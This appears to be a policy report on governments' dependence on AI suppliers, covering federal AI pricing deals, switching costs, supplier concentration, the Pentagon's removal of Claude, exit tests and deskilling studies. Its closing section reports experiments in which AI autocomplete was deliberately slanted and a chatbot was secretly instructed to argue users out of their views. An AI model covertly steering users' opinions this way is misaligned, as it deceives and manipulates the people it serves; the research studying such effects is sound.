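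Federal purchasing rules have long covered a related problem called buying-in. A company buys in when it offers a price below its expected costs and plans to recover the loss later through overpriced contract changes or expensive follow-on contracts. The rules don't ban this, but they require contracting officers to stop the company from recovering its loss that way, for example by agreeing prices for later years at the start.

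The OneGov deals showed little public sign of such agreements. When FedScoop looked for renewal terms a month before the offers ended, a reseller's page for Gemini stated that customers would have to renew "at a per user price". The page for ChatGPT described price tiers based on the number of users, and the one for Claude gave only the end date.

The low prices do not prove that the companies were buying in, because that depends on what they expected to do later. All three may have been matching one another's prices. But a competitor, Ask Sage, which sells its own AI platform, challenged the deals in August 2025 before the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, which also hears disputes over federal contracts. Overseers should watch for such protests because rivals are quick to notice when a low price shuts them out, though they also have a reason to exaggerate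 the harm.

### GSA's case, and what happened at renewal

In its defence, GSA says agencies wanted to try the technology before committing to a long purchasing process. Laura Stanton, who runs its buying arm, also argues that agencies lose bargaining power when each negotiates separately for the same software. The trial gave agencies three competing products, which is sensible in a market that changes this fast. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a senior GSA official warns against committing to the AI equivalents of AltaVista or Ask Jeeves, two early search engines that lost out to Google.

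GSA credits its OneGov AI agreements with about $1.4 billion in savings, or roughly $400 for each of the 3.5 million employees it counts as having access. If that figure is the difference between promotional and list prices, it overstates the benefit, because few agencies would have bought full-price subscriptions for everyone. In that case, it would also roughly measure the discount that agencies stood to lose.

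The new terms charge by the token, a unit of text that is often part of a word and that AI companies use to measure how much customers use their products. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) and *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) report the changes.

| Product | First price, per agency | End of first offer, with extensions | Next terms |
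|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 | 30 September 2026 | 50 per cent off token prices until 31 December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 | 31 October 2026 | 40 per cent off token prices |
| Gemini | $0.47 | 15 November 2026 | None announced by 27 October |

Suppose an agency's staff use $2 million worth of tokens a year at list prices. The agency paid a dollar for ChatGPT in the first year and would now pay $1 million. Claude usage worth $2 million at list prices would cost it $1.2 million. Tillipman could cite the increase from a dollar, and GSA could cite the discount that commercial customers do not get.

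The new contracts do little to lock agencies in. Neither requires a minimum purchase, and OpenAI also waived a monthly fee of $15 per user, so an agency can use less or move to a rival without a contractual penalty. This counts against the most pessimistic reading of the promotion, though the companies may still be trying to win users and could raise prices later. A percentage discount limits the price only if the contract also fixes the list price.

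Budgeting has become harder. Wilkinson cites warnings from the research firms Gartner and Forrester that token costs are difficult to predict and that a few heavy users can account for much of the bill. Will (2026) reports in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* that GSA's own platform, previously a free alternative, began charging a platform fee on top of usage costs in September.

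There appear to be no public figures yet on agencies' spending on the products or use of them since the new terms began. If use fell sharply once agencies had to pay, that would be good evidence that they were not locked in. Steady use would be harder to interpret because people also keep paying for tools they like. Token billing should give each agency a regular record of its use, which overseers could ask to see.

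### How much can a supplier overcharge?

Tillipman's argument depends on switching cost, everything an institution must spend or lose to change suppliers or systems. A simple model shows what that cost is worth to the supplier.

Suppose an agency expects to need a service for *n* more years. Its current supplier charges *p* a year, a rival would charge *c* a year for an equally good service, and switching would cost *S*. Staying costs *n* × *p* and leaving costs *S* + *n* × *c*, so the agency saves money by leaving only if *n* × *p* is larger. The supplier can therefore charge up to *S* ÷ *n* a year more than its rival before the agency has a financial reason to leave.

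If switching would cost the benefits office $3 million and the office expects to need the service for three more years, its supplier can overcharge it by up to $1 million a year. The $3 million might include $1.2 million for running two systems side by side, $800,000 for retraining staff, $600,000 for a new purchasing process and security approval, and $400,000 for rewriting the instructions that contain the office's rules.

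A rival that paid half of the office's switching costs would lower the maximum overcharge to $500,000 a year. This can happen in practice. Garland (2025), writing for the technology trade group NetChoice, says new entrants "will discount deeply for a chance" at government business. If the office instead moved more of its work onto the system and its switching costs doubled, the maximum would rise to $2 million a year.

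The model also explains the one-dollar price without assuming a secret plan. A supplier that expects to earn an extra $3 million from a customer later can afford to lose nearly that much to win the customer now, and competition may force it to. Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer describe this pattern of bargains followed by rip-offs in *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007). If suppliers compete hard enough at the start, the early discount may make up for the later overcharge. That is a good financial argument for GSA's approach, but an agency can still be dependent on a supplier even if it breaks even.

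A fair price doesn't rule out influence either. The benefits office's lawyer would have had the same reason to soften the bill even if the supplier had never overcharged. In that case, an overseer who checked only for excessive prices would have found nothing wrong.

Estimating *S* is the hardest part. Garland describes widespread uncertainty among agencies about what software they use and what they pay for it. Even with good accounts, some costs appear only when an institution tries to leave. Tillipman (2026) notes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that the military reportedly kept using Claude in operations in Iran even as the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

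### Counting suppliers, and the models they resell

An agency can negotiate better if it has other suppliers to turn to. Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. The index runs from near zero, for a market with many tiny suppliers, to 10,000 for a monopoly. The 2023 US merger guidelines class a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

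Suppose a government buys its AI systems from five suppliers with shares of 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent. The index is:

50² + 20² + 15² + 10² + 5² = 2,500 + 400 + 225 + 100 + 25 = 3,250

Now suppose that the suppliers with 50, 20 and 10 per cent all resell the same company's model. The government really depends on that company for 80 per cent of its systems, so the index is:

80² + 15² + 5² = 6,400 + 225 + 25 = 6,650

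Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same index value. That number falls from about three to one and a half, although the invoices still list five suppliers.

Resale of this kind is common in government computing. During the Biden administration, Eyre pointed out in *Promoting Competition in Federal AI Procurement* that many contractors sell AI services to federal agencies, but most of the computing power comes from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Dawson and colleagues found that 87 per cent of federal AI vendors held only one or two contracts, while the largest firms by value included Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton. They saw this mix as healthy, but the number of vendors does not show how many different models the government uses. To find out, an auditor would need each vendor to name the models and cloud services behind its product,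 much as some financial supervisors require banks to register their technology suppliers.

Shares of spending would be almost meaningless for products that cost a dollar per agency, so shares of active users or completed tasks would be better. A government-wide concentration index can also hide dependence within agencies. If five agencies of equal size each relied on a different supplier, the government's index would be 2,000, but each agency's would be 10,000. Even an agency with only one supplier might be safe if it could move to another in a month.

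### Canada's register and the 46 per cent mistake

Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in it. Government departments had built 43.3 per cent of the systems and outside vendors 38.1 per cent; 6.1 per cent were open source.

Microsoft is the most prominent outside vendor in the study, with 46 systems, about 11 per cent of the register and roughly 30 per cent of the systems that vendors built. SamSearch, which sells software to government contractors, misread that count as a percentage and reported that Microsoft supplied 46 per cent of the registered systems.

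Even the correct figure does not measure dependence well, because it gives a small pilot the same weight as a system that screens travellers at the border. Of the registered systems, 44 per cent were in development and 39 per cent were in use. The register's "in-house" label can also mislead, since a department might write its own chatbot around a company's model. Das and colleagues list fields for the developer and vendor, but none for the underlying model.

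Differences between departments are more informative. The Canada School of Public Service drew on 33 vendors or other outside developers, while some organisations depended entirely on one. An auditor could start with those organisations and ask how much of their work would stop without that supplier. The register is little help in answering this, because its entries rarely explain how staff learn to use a system or work around its failures.

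The register also covers only 42 organisations, although Canada has more than 200 federal departments and agencies. It has no entry under the name Chinook, a publicly criticised tool that immigration officers use to process visa applications, though Das and colleagues note that the tool may appear under another description. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025), the first version drew on existing data, and officials planned to improve it after public consultations in 2026. Adding a field for the underlying model would be useful.

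### Warning signs in contracts

Contracts contain details that a register leaves out. For its April 2026 audit, GAO examined 13 AI acquisitions at the Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs departments and at GSA, covering 44 contracts and other agreements. The cases show what can go wrong but not how often, because GAO did not choose them to represent the whole government.

An agency that makes a sole-source award, buying from one supplier without competition, may have no alternative. Federal rules allow this for some follow-on contracts if changing supplier would duplicate substantial costs that the agency could not expect to recover through competition. The agency must justify the decision in writing, which can give an overseer a signed statement of what switching would cost. But a supplier may also win a sole-source award because it has the only suitable product, so the reasons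 for these awards are better evidence of dependence than their number.

Official competition figures can also hide dependence. GAO explains that orders under GSA's catalogue of pre-approved suppliers count as "full and open competition". Agencies can buy ChatGPT through that catalogue, so an agency that never seriously considered another chatbot could still report a competitive purchase. Garland uses the term "zombie competitions" for contests that the existing supplier has effectively won before they start. An overseer should also check how many companies made offers and how often the existing supplier won.

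**Growing scope.** Contract changes can show a system spreading into new work, as the benefits office's system did. But most successful contracts grow, so an auditor should look for growth that no one at the agency planned. GSA, for instance, bought software to track building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot that GSA had not asked for. Such additions may be useful, but if they come with an existing product, there may be no separate purchase to review.

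**Missing exit terms.** An agency needs the right to take its data to another supplier in a usable form. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a system that assessed disaster damage from aerial images, but could not share the results with state agencies and other federal partners because it had not secured certain data rights. For a chatbot, useful exports would include saved projects and written instructions as well as the original documents.

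White House budget office guidance from April 2025 directs agencies to address supplier lock-in in their AI contracts and to encourage offers that let them move data and models. An overseer can check for these terms when an agency signs a contract, long before the agency wants to leave. A missing renewal price deserves the same attention, particularly after a cheap trial.

All five agencies that GAO interviewed, including the Commerce Department, had trouble getting access to technical specialists. Officials working on a Veterans Affairs system for benefits claims struggled even to set criteria for choosing a vendor. An agency without such specialists may have to rely on its supplier's account of how well the product works.

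In some of GAO's cases, however, agencies could still judge a product and refuse it. The Army rejected an offer to license targeting software for about $300,000 per vehicle per year, which would have cost more than $500 million annually. By February 2026, agencies had retired three of the 13 systems. Veterans Affairs dropped one, which looked for signs of suicide risk in survey responses, because it didn't improve enough on what the department already had to justify its cost. But dropping a specialised tool is easier than withdrawing a chatbot that staff use every day.

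Veterans Affairs did not record what it learned from retiring the survey system. None of the four agencies with cases in the audit required staff to collect such lessons, and all four accepted GAO's recommendation to start. Those records would help an overseer see what it actually cost to leave a system.

Purchase records also omit products that staff use without permission. In a Thomson Reuters study that FedScoop cites, 27 per cent of government professionals reported using AI tools that their organisation had not approved. If an agency cancels a popular chatbot and its staff switch to personal accounts, their reliance will appear to end in the contract data even though it continues.

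### Do open-weight models make it easier to leave?

A developer releases an open-weight model by publishing the numbers that determine how it responds, so anyone can download and run it. This removes some important kinds of dependence. The developer cannot switch off a copy that an office already holds or raise the price of running it. The office can also move the model between hosting companies, which should reduce its switching cost.

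In a joint investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China found several ways open-weight models could create dependence. They examined the use of Chinese models by Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on infrastructure in the United States. One assistant handles about 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts. Yet neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so an auditor searching their accounts for such payments would have found none.

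Companies choose Chinese AI models for ordinary reasons. The two committee chairmen acknowledge in *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) that the models can offer good performance, lower costs and more room for customisation. Heavy use is therefore weak evidence of lock-in, though the committees argue that Beijing wants foreign users to become dependent and supports developers that sell at a loss. They also found that some newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and cite reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

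Those changes would matter most to a company that needs new versions. It could normally keep running an old copy under the old licence, but that copy would fall behind competing models. Customisation also makes switching harder, because a company that has adapted one model to its records and procedures will have to repeat and test much of that work on another.

The committees compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. The comparison is a fair warning about delay, but it may exaggerate how hard a model is to replace. Changing a model does not require crews to visit thousands of radio towers, and the House Homeland Security Committee itself estimates that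 replacing one can take "months of work". A company that keeps a second model tested and ready might need less time.

Finding the models could be harder than replacing them, because developers can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components inside an AI product. They also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work, a ban that would be hard to enforce without such a list. If vendors had to name American models too, an auditor could calculate the concentration index by model and see when several suppliers were reselling the same one.

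## What happens when an institution tries to leave?

Procurement records let an overseer estimate what it would cost to leave a supplier. An exit test, the planned or forced withdrawal of a system, shows how long leaving takes and what it costs. In principle this is better evidence of dependence than spending or use. Two benefits offices might each write 80 per cent of their letters with AI and spend the same amount on it. If the system failed, one might clear its backlog in a week while the other was still behind at the end of the year.

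Real withdrawals are harder to interpret because the result depends on how much warning staff get, what they use instead and whether they want the exit to succeed. All three affected the Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

Claude was the first AI model approved for the US military's classified networks, and Anthropic announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, according to Reuters' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The two sides then disagreed about terms. Anthropic wanted guarantees that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes" and argued that existing rules already prohibited what Anthropic feared. The exit went as follows:

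- 27 February 2026: President Trump told most agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but gave the Pentagon six months because Claude was already part of military platforms, according to *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk.
- 6 March: A memo gave commanders 180 days to remove Claude, and contractors the same time to stop using it on defence work, as CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports.
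- 17 March: The Pentagon's chief AI officer expected to need more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran to other products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).
- 1 May: The Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*).
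- 10 September: Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, estimated that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. He said the work on Maven, Palantir's intelligence and targeting platform, had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).
- 25 September: A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).
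- Early October: The BBC reported that Claude was still in Maven.
- 11 October: Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on television that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

The lawsuits continued after the exit. A federal judge in California had sided with Anthropic in a parallel case under a different law. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the September decision, and that request was pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

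### How late, and at what cost?

The memo's 180 days ran out on 2 September, so the Pentagon missed the deadline by about four weeks even if the last tenth of the work moved on Michael's schedule. That is still much faster than some people expected. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Either such estimates were too high or the Pentagon shortened its usual checks, which would be a different drawback of leaving.

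The date Claude left Maven is uncertain. If Michael was right, the BBC's report was wrong or described something else. Both could be partly right, because Maven contained prompts and automated workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and some of these might have remained after the model was removed. Sankar's company sells Maven and benefits if customers believe that models are easy to swap. An auditor could establish the date from logs showing when each system last sent a query to Claude.

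The Pentagon has not published the total cost of replacing Claude. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*) that installing a new model was simple, but staff then had to reconnect it to other software, get security approval and learn how it behaves. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, worried that people would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while the new model made different ones. An overseer who stopped measuring on the day of the switch would miss these new mistakes.

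Some of the delay came from people who did not want to leave. Reuters found staff "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building workflows with Claude, and a chief information officer at one federal agency planned to drag out the phase-out in the hope of a settlement. An exit can therefore be slow because people like the product or hope a dispute will be settled, as well as because leaving is difficult.

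Michael had predicted in March that disruption would be "minimal", according to MeriTalk's *DOD CTO Predicts Minimal Disruption in Anthropic Exit*, and in September he said the move had "been great". He was responsible for the policy, so outside evidence would be more convincing. Starting in early March, the Pentagon had 25 heavy AI users in five regional commands compare rival models on a separate platform. A senior official told Bloomberg that these users had objected less than expected to trying other models, but the official would not share any measurements (*Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic*, 2026, reprinted in The Star).

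Two administrative records from the exit are useful evidence of dependence because officials did not create them to argue about it. The first is the deadline, which was immediate for most agencies and six months away for the Pentagon. The difference is a rough official estimate of how much more the Pentagon relied on Claude. The second is the file of exemption requests. According to CBS News, only the Pentagon's chief information officer could grant exemptions, and only for critical operations with "no viable alternative". The requests would show where commanders believed they could not manage without Claude, although some may have asked just to avoid switching.

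### Why changing suppliers proves less than doing without AI

The Pentagon replaced Claude with other AI. Sankar listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and said that application developers could choose among them. Michael called the earlier reliance on one model a mistake. The exit also helped smaller suppliers. Several, including Smack Technologies, a company with 19 employees, reported a surge of interest from the military (Stone, 2026, *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*). This is good evidence that the Pentagon could do without Anthropic, but it is little help in judging whether it could do without AI.

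Reliance on AI in general may even have grown during the exit. One official told Vincent that staff had to run work through AI at least once before bringing it into the official's office. Sankar claims that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person with AI can now do it in four hours. If he is right, and the planners worked ten eight-hour days, the job went from 4,000 hours of work to four. Changing from Claude to ChatGPT does not show whether a command could still do this work without any AI. It would need the 50 planners back, and it may no longer employ or train them.

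One official told Reuters that staff were doing some of Claude's former tasks, such as searching large datasets, by hand in Microsoft Excel. The official didn't say how much slower this was, and there is no other sign of what happened without AI.

In spring 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the work of software developers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In their first study, of more than 8,000 users, Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for getting around internet blocks rose at the same time, so some of the recovery may have come from people regaining access. In a later version, with more than 36,000 users, less experienced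 developers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones did less on routine tasks. ChatGPT was only four months old, so few people could have lost skills by relying on it, and the same block today might have very different results.

### Two exits from Microsoft

Exits from office software have a longer history and better figures. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein decided in 2024 to replace Microsoft's products with open-source ones, partly to gain more control over its systems. By October 2025 it had moved more than 40,000 mailboxes off Microsoft's email software in about six months. In December its digital ministry reported that almost 80 per cent of workplaces outside the tax administration had switched to LibreOffice, a free office suite. The ministry expected to save more than €15 million a year in licence fees, with one-off spending of €9 million in 2026.

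On those figures, the 2026 spending would pay for itself in a little over seven months. But the figures probably leave out much of the time staff lost, so €9 million is best treated as a minimum for the switching cost in the earlier pricing model. Courts and police complained of email problems during the move, and the minister in charge, Dirk Schrödter, acknowledged mistakes. An opposition politician argued that far fewer than 80 per cent of staff could work properly with the new software. The remaining 20 per cent may be the most useful figure for an overseer, because those workplaces still needed Microsoft Office to run specialised programs, which an average cost per computer would not have shown.

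An institution can also leave and then return, as Munich did. The city began replacing Windows with Linux, a free operating system, in the mid-2000s and had moved nearly 15,000 computers by 2013. Four years later, after complaints about compatibility and a change of mayor, the council voted to return to Windows at an estimated cost of €50 million. Supporters of Linux blamed politics and poor IT management, and they may have been right. Whatever the reason for the return, an auditor who visited in 2013 would have recorded a successful exit.

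### Do people lose skills after using AI?

A rival supplier can replace software within months, but lost skills may take longer to recover. The most widely discussed evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) describes four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. The researchers measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

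After the software arrived, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used it. This let the researchers compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
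| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31 per cent lower.

This result is worrying, but the study could not show that AI caused the fall because it had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software. Anything else that changed that winter could be responsible. The workload, for example, rose from 795 examinations in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and busier doctors may find fewer adenomas. In randomised trials, such software usually raises detection, yet here doctors using it found adenomas at a lower rate than they had without it a few months earlier, which suggests that the patients or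 working conditions had also changed. The study also did not follow the doctors long enough to show whether they would have recovered after a few weeks without AI. A firmer replication would give the software to randomly chosen centres, keep the others as controls, and then withdraw it for long enough to see whether the difference closed.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of withdrawing AI in a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary version of GPT-4 did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students who never had AI, but 17 per cent worse on an exam that both groups took without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. The students were still learning, so the experiment concerns people who fail to acquire skills rather than experts who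 lose them. In the benefits office, it applies best to caseworkers hired after the system arrived.

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off parts of the automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly sound, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and noticing that an instrument had failed. An exit test that measured only how fast caseworkers typed letters could likewise miss a decline in their ability to judge a difficult claim.

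### How to run a planned exit test

The benefits office could test its ability to leave, so an overseer does not have to wait for a political dispute or a regulator's ban to find out. The office should start by choosing both common tasks, such as ordinary decision letters, and rare ones that need judgment, such as appeals involving conflicting rules. It should try tasks whose failure would endanger someone only after it has tried the safer ones.

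The office would then assign similar teams at random to three groups. One keeps the current system, another gets a rival's product and the last works without AI. Comparing the first two groups shows how much the office depends on its supplier, and comparing the first and last shows how much it depends on AI. Teams should not know of the test long in advance, and the supplier should not help them beyond its normal service. Suppose the results look like this, with errors counted over the last three weeks:

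| Group | Letters a day before the test | First week | Eighth week | Letters with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current system | 100 | 100 | 100 | 4% |
| Rival system | 100 | 80 | 99 | 4% |
| No AI | 100 | 45 | 60 | 7% |

This imaginary office could leave its supplier within two months, but to stop using AI it would have to hire about two-thirds more caseworkers (100 ÷ 60 ≈ 1.67), and its letters would still contain more errors. Being able to leave the supplier might satisfy a buyer, but a legislature worried about the state's own abilities would care more about the office's dependence on AI.

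Recovery time should be defined in advance so that nobody can adjust the definition afterwards. It could be the number of working days until a group's output has stayed within 5 per cent of the first group's for a full week. By that definition, the group without AI did not recover during the test.

Detecting a change in quality takes more data. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 4 to 7 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, reviewers would need about 900 letters from each group. At 60 letters a day, the group without AI would take 15 working days to write them. Reviewers would need more letters in practice, because letters by the same caseworker tend to contain the same mistakes. They should not know which group wrote a letter. Following Kahn's warning, the office could also put a few deliberate errors into drafts from both AI systems and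 count how many the caseworkers catch.

The test should also record who could order the withdrawal, who could grant exceptions, and who settled doubtful claims while the system was absent. At the Pentagon, authority over exceptions was clear because one named official approved them. If caseworkers had to ask the supplier how the office interprets its own rules, that would matter more than a week of slower work. If no manager believes they have the power to switch a system off, the office has a problem that output figures will not show.

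### Are exit tests worth the cost and risk?

If ten caseworkers lost about half their output for eight weeks, the office would lose the equivalent of 40 weeks of one person's work, which is a lot but not ruinous. Studying accidental withdrawals, such as outages, would take less staff time. When export controls took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, every agency and company that used them had an unplanned exit test, and those with baseline figures could have measured the effect. But accidental withdrawals don't assign people to groups at random, and people often just wait for a short outage to end.

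Harm to the public is a more serious objection. Someone can lose their home because a benefit payment is late, and a missed adenoma can become cancer. Much of the testing can use old cases whose correct outcome is known. Caseworkers could decide last year's appeals without AI, and doctors could look for growths in recorded examinations. For live work, the office could have a second team check every letter before posting it, and could decide in advance how much delay would end the test. These protections make the test less realistic, because people may work differently when they know a mistake cannot hurt anyone.

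Staff behavior can also distort short tests. Staff who know the system will return may postpone their hardest cases, which makes the office look less dependent than it is, while those who dislike the test may work slowly and make it look more dependent. Results also go out of date as experienced people retire, so the office would need to repeat the test every year or two.

Institutions can also rehearse for the test. A manager who knows the date could clear the backlog, choose the most experienced team and borrow staff from elsewhere. Random selection and short notice make this harder, and an auditor can check whether overtime or staff transfers rose just before the test. But practice does harm only when it is limited to the people being tested. If the whole office practises working without the system, leaving becomes easier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied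 since January 2025, similarly requires banks and other financial firms to have exit plans for technology services that support critical functions, and to test those plans sufficiently.

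## Can a shift in public opinion be traced to an AI system?

An exit test works because an auditor can count the letters an office produces. Public opinion is harder to measure and changes for many reasons at once. If millions of people write with the same AI system and the polls then shift, an overseer has to separate the system's effect from everything else that happened that year. Experiments show that AI tools can change what individuals think, but there is much less evidence about whole populations. An overseer will usually find it easier to prove that a system is slanted than that the slant changed public opinion.

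A slanted system has a directional bias, meaning that it consistently moves text or opinion towards one side of an issue. The operator may have put it there, or it may come from training data that nobody checked.

### Autocomplete and the writer's own opinion

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested this kind of bias on 2,582 people in two experiments, published in Science Advances in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. They built a word processor that suggested how to continue a sentence, as many email programs do. Dolan (2026) describes the experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

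In the first study, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote without help. Others saw autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing, and could accept them by pressing tab. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. On a five-point scale, people with autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote without help. The list had a weaker effect, so the arguments cannot explain the whole shift. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30 per cent of the autocomplete group who accepted no suggestions.

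The second experiment asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before they wrote. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. People who saw them moved from their earlier answers towards the AI's side, while the control group's opinions did not shift.

Most people who saw the biased suggestions described the AI as reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them. The researchers warned some participants about the bias beforehand and told others afterwards, but their views shifted just as much.

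The researchers don't know why the warnings failed, because they did not design the experiments to isolate a mechanism. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have just written, or work out what they think from their own words. In either case a warning comes too late or does too little, since the person has still written the essay. The suggestions may also have made one side's arguments easier to remember, which would help explain why opinions shifted even among people who rejected every suggestion. The researchers measured opinions only soon after the writing task, so the experiments can't show whether the change lasted.

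### Chatbots that argue openly

Warnings can work better when people know they are in an argument. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, while ChatGPT tried to talk them out of it. Some first read that ChatGPT had learned from sources skewed towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message cut the persuasive effect by 28 per cent, and the people who read it wrote more and argued back harder. A milder notice that mentioned bias without naming a side reduced persuasion less. An autocomplete user has no opponent to argue with, which may be part of the reason the earlier warnings had no effect.

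Openly persuasive chatbots have large immediate effects on opinion. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar conversations in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about ten points. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

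*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader, including professional canvassers and champion debaters. The AI was more persuasive than all of them, even after the debaters had practised against it. Its advantage seems to come from volume. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted well how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were true.

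Most of this effect fades. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* found that roughly 40 per cent of the shift remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and their team contacted 2,782 people again five to ten months after their conversations, and the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. An overseer who surveys people a year after a burst of persuasion may therefore find almost no effect, even if it came just before a vote.

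### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

All of these experiments gave people a topic and made sure they engaged with it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied what happens when people choose their own topics. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the conversation gave it a natural opening. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

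The single open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread), and the eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved them by 0.034. In an imaginary vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have changed the result by 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion by about one. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of the hidden persuasion just touched zero.

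The main difficulty was reaching people. The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations. After five weeks only a third of the group had seen a mention, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, but four in ten people still never saw one. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open argument. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings received over twice as many persuasive messages, but their views shifted no further.

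Users in the treatment group were slightly more likely than the control group to call the chatbot biased, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that tried this in secret could lose customers, and would be easier to catch if it pushed harder.

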